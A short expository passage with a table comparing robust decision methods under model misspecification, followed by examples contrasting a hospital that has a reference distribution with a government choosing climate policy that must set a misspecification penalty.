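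| KL-penalised training | A reference model and β | A few estimates are far too high |
| Worst distribution near the posterior | The posterior, the losses and C | The true error lies outside the limit, or affects every action's score equally |
| Criterion of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues | A set of structured models, the utilities and λ | The penalty does not reflect where the models go wrong |

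A hospital with records of thousands of ordinary prescriptions has a natural reference distribution, and can use it without specifying how its model of the drug might be wrong. A government choosing a climate policy has several models but few past policies to sample from, so a penalty for misspecification is easier to apply. The government must still choose the size of the penalty, which it cannot work out from the models.
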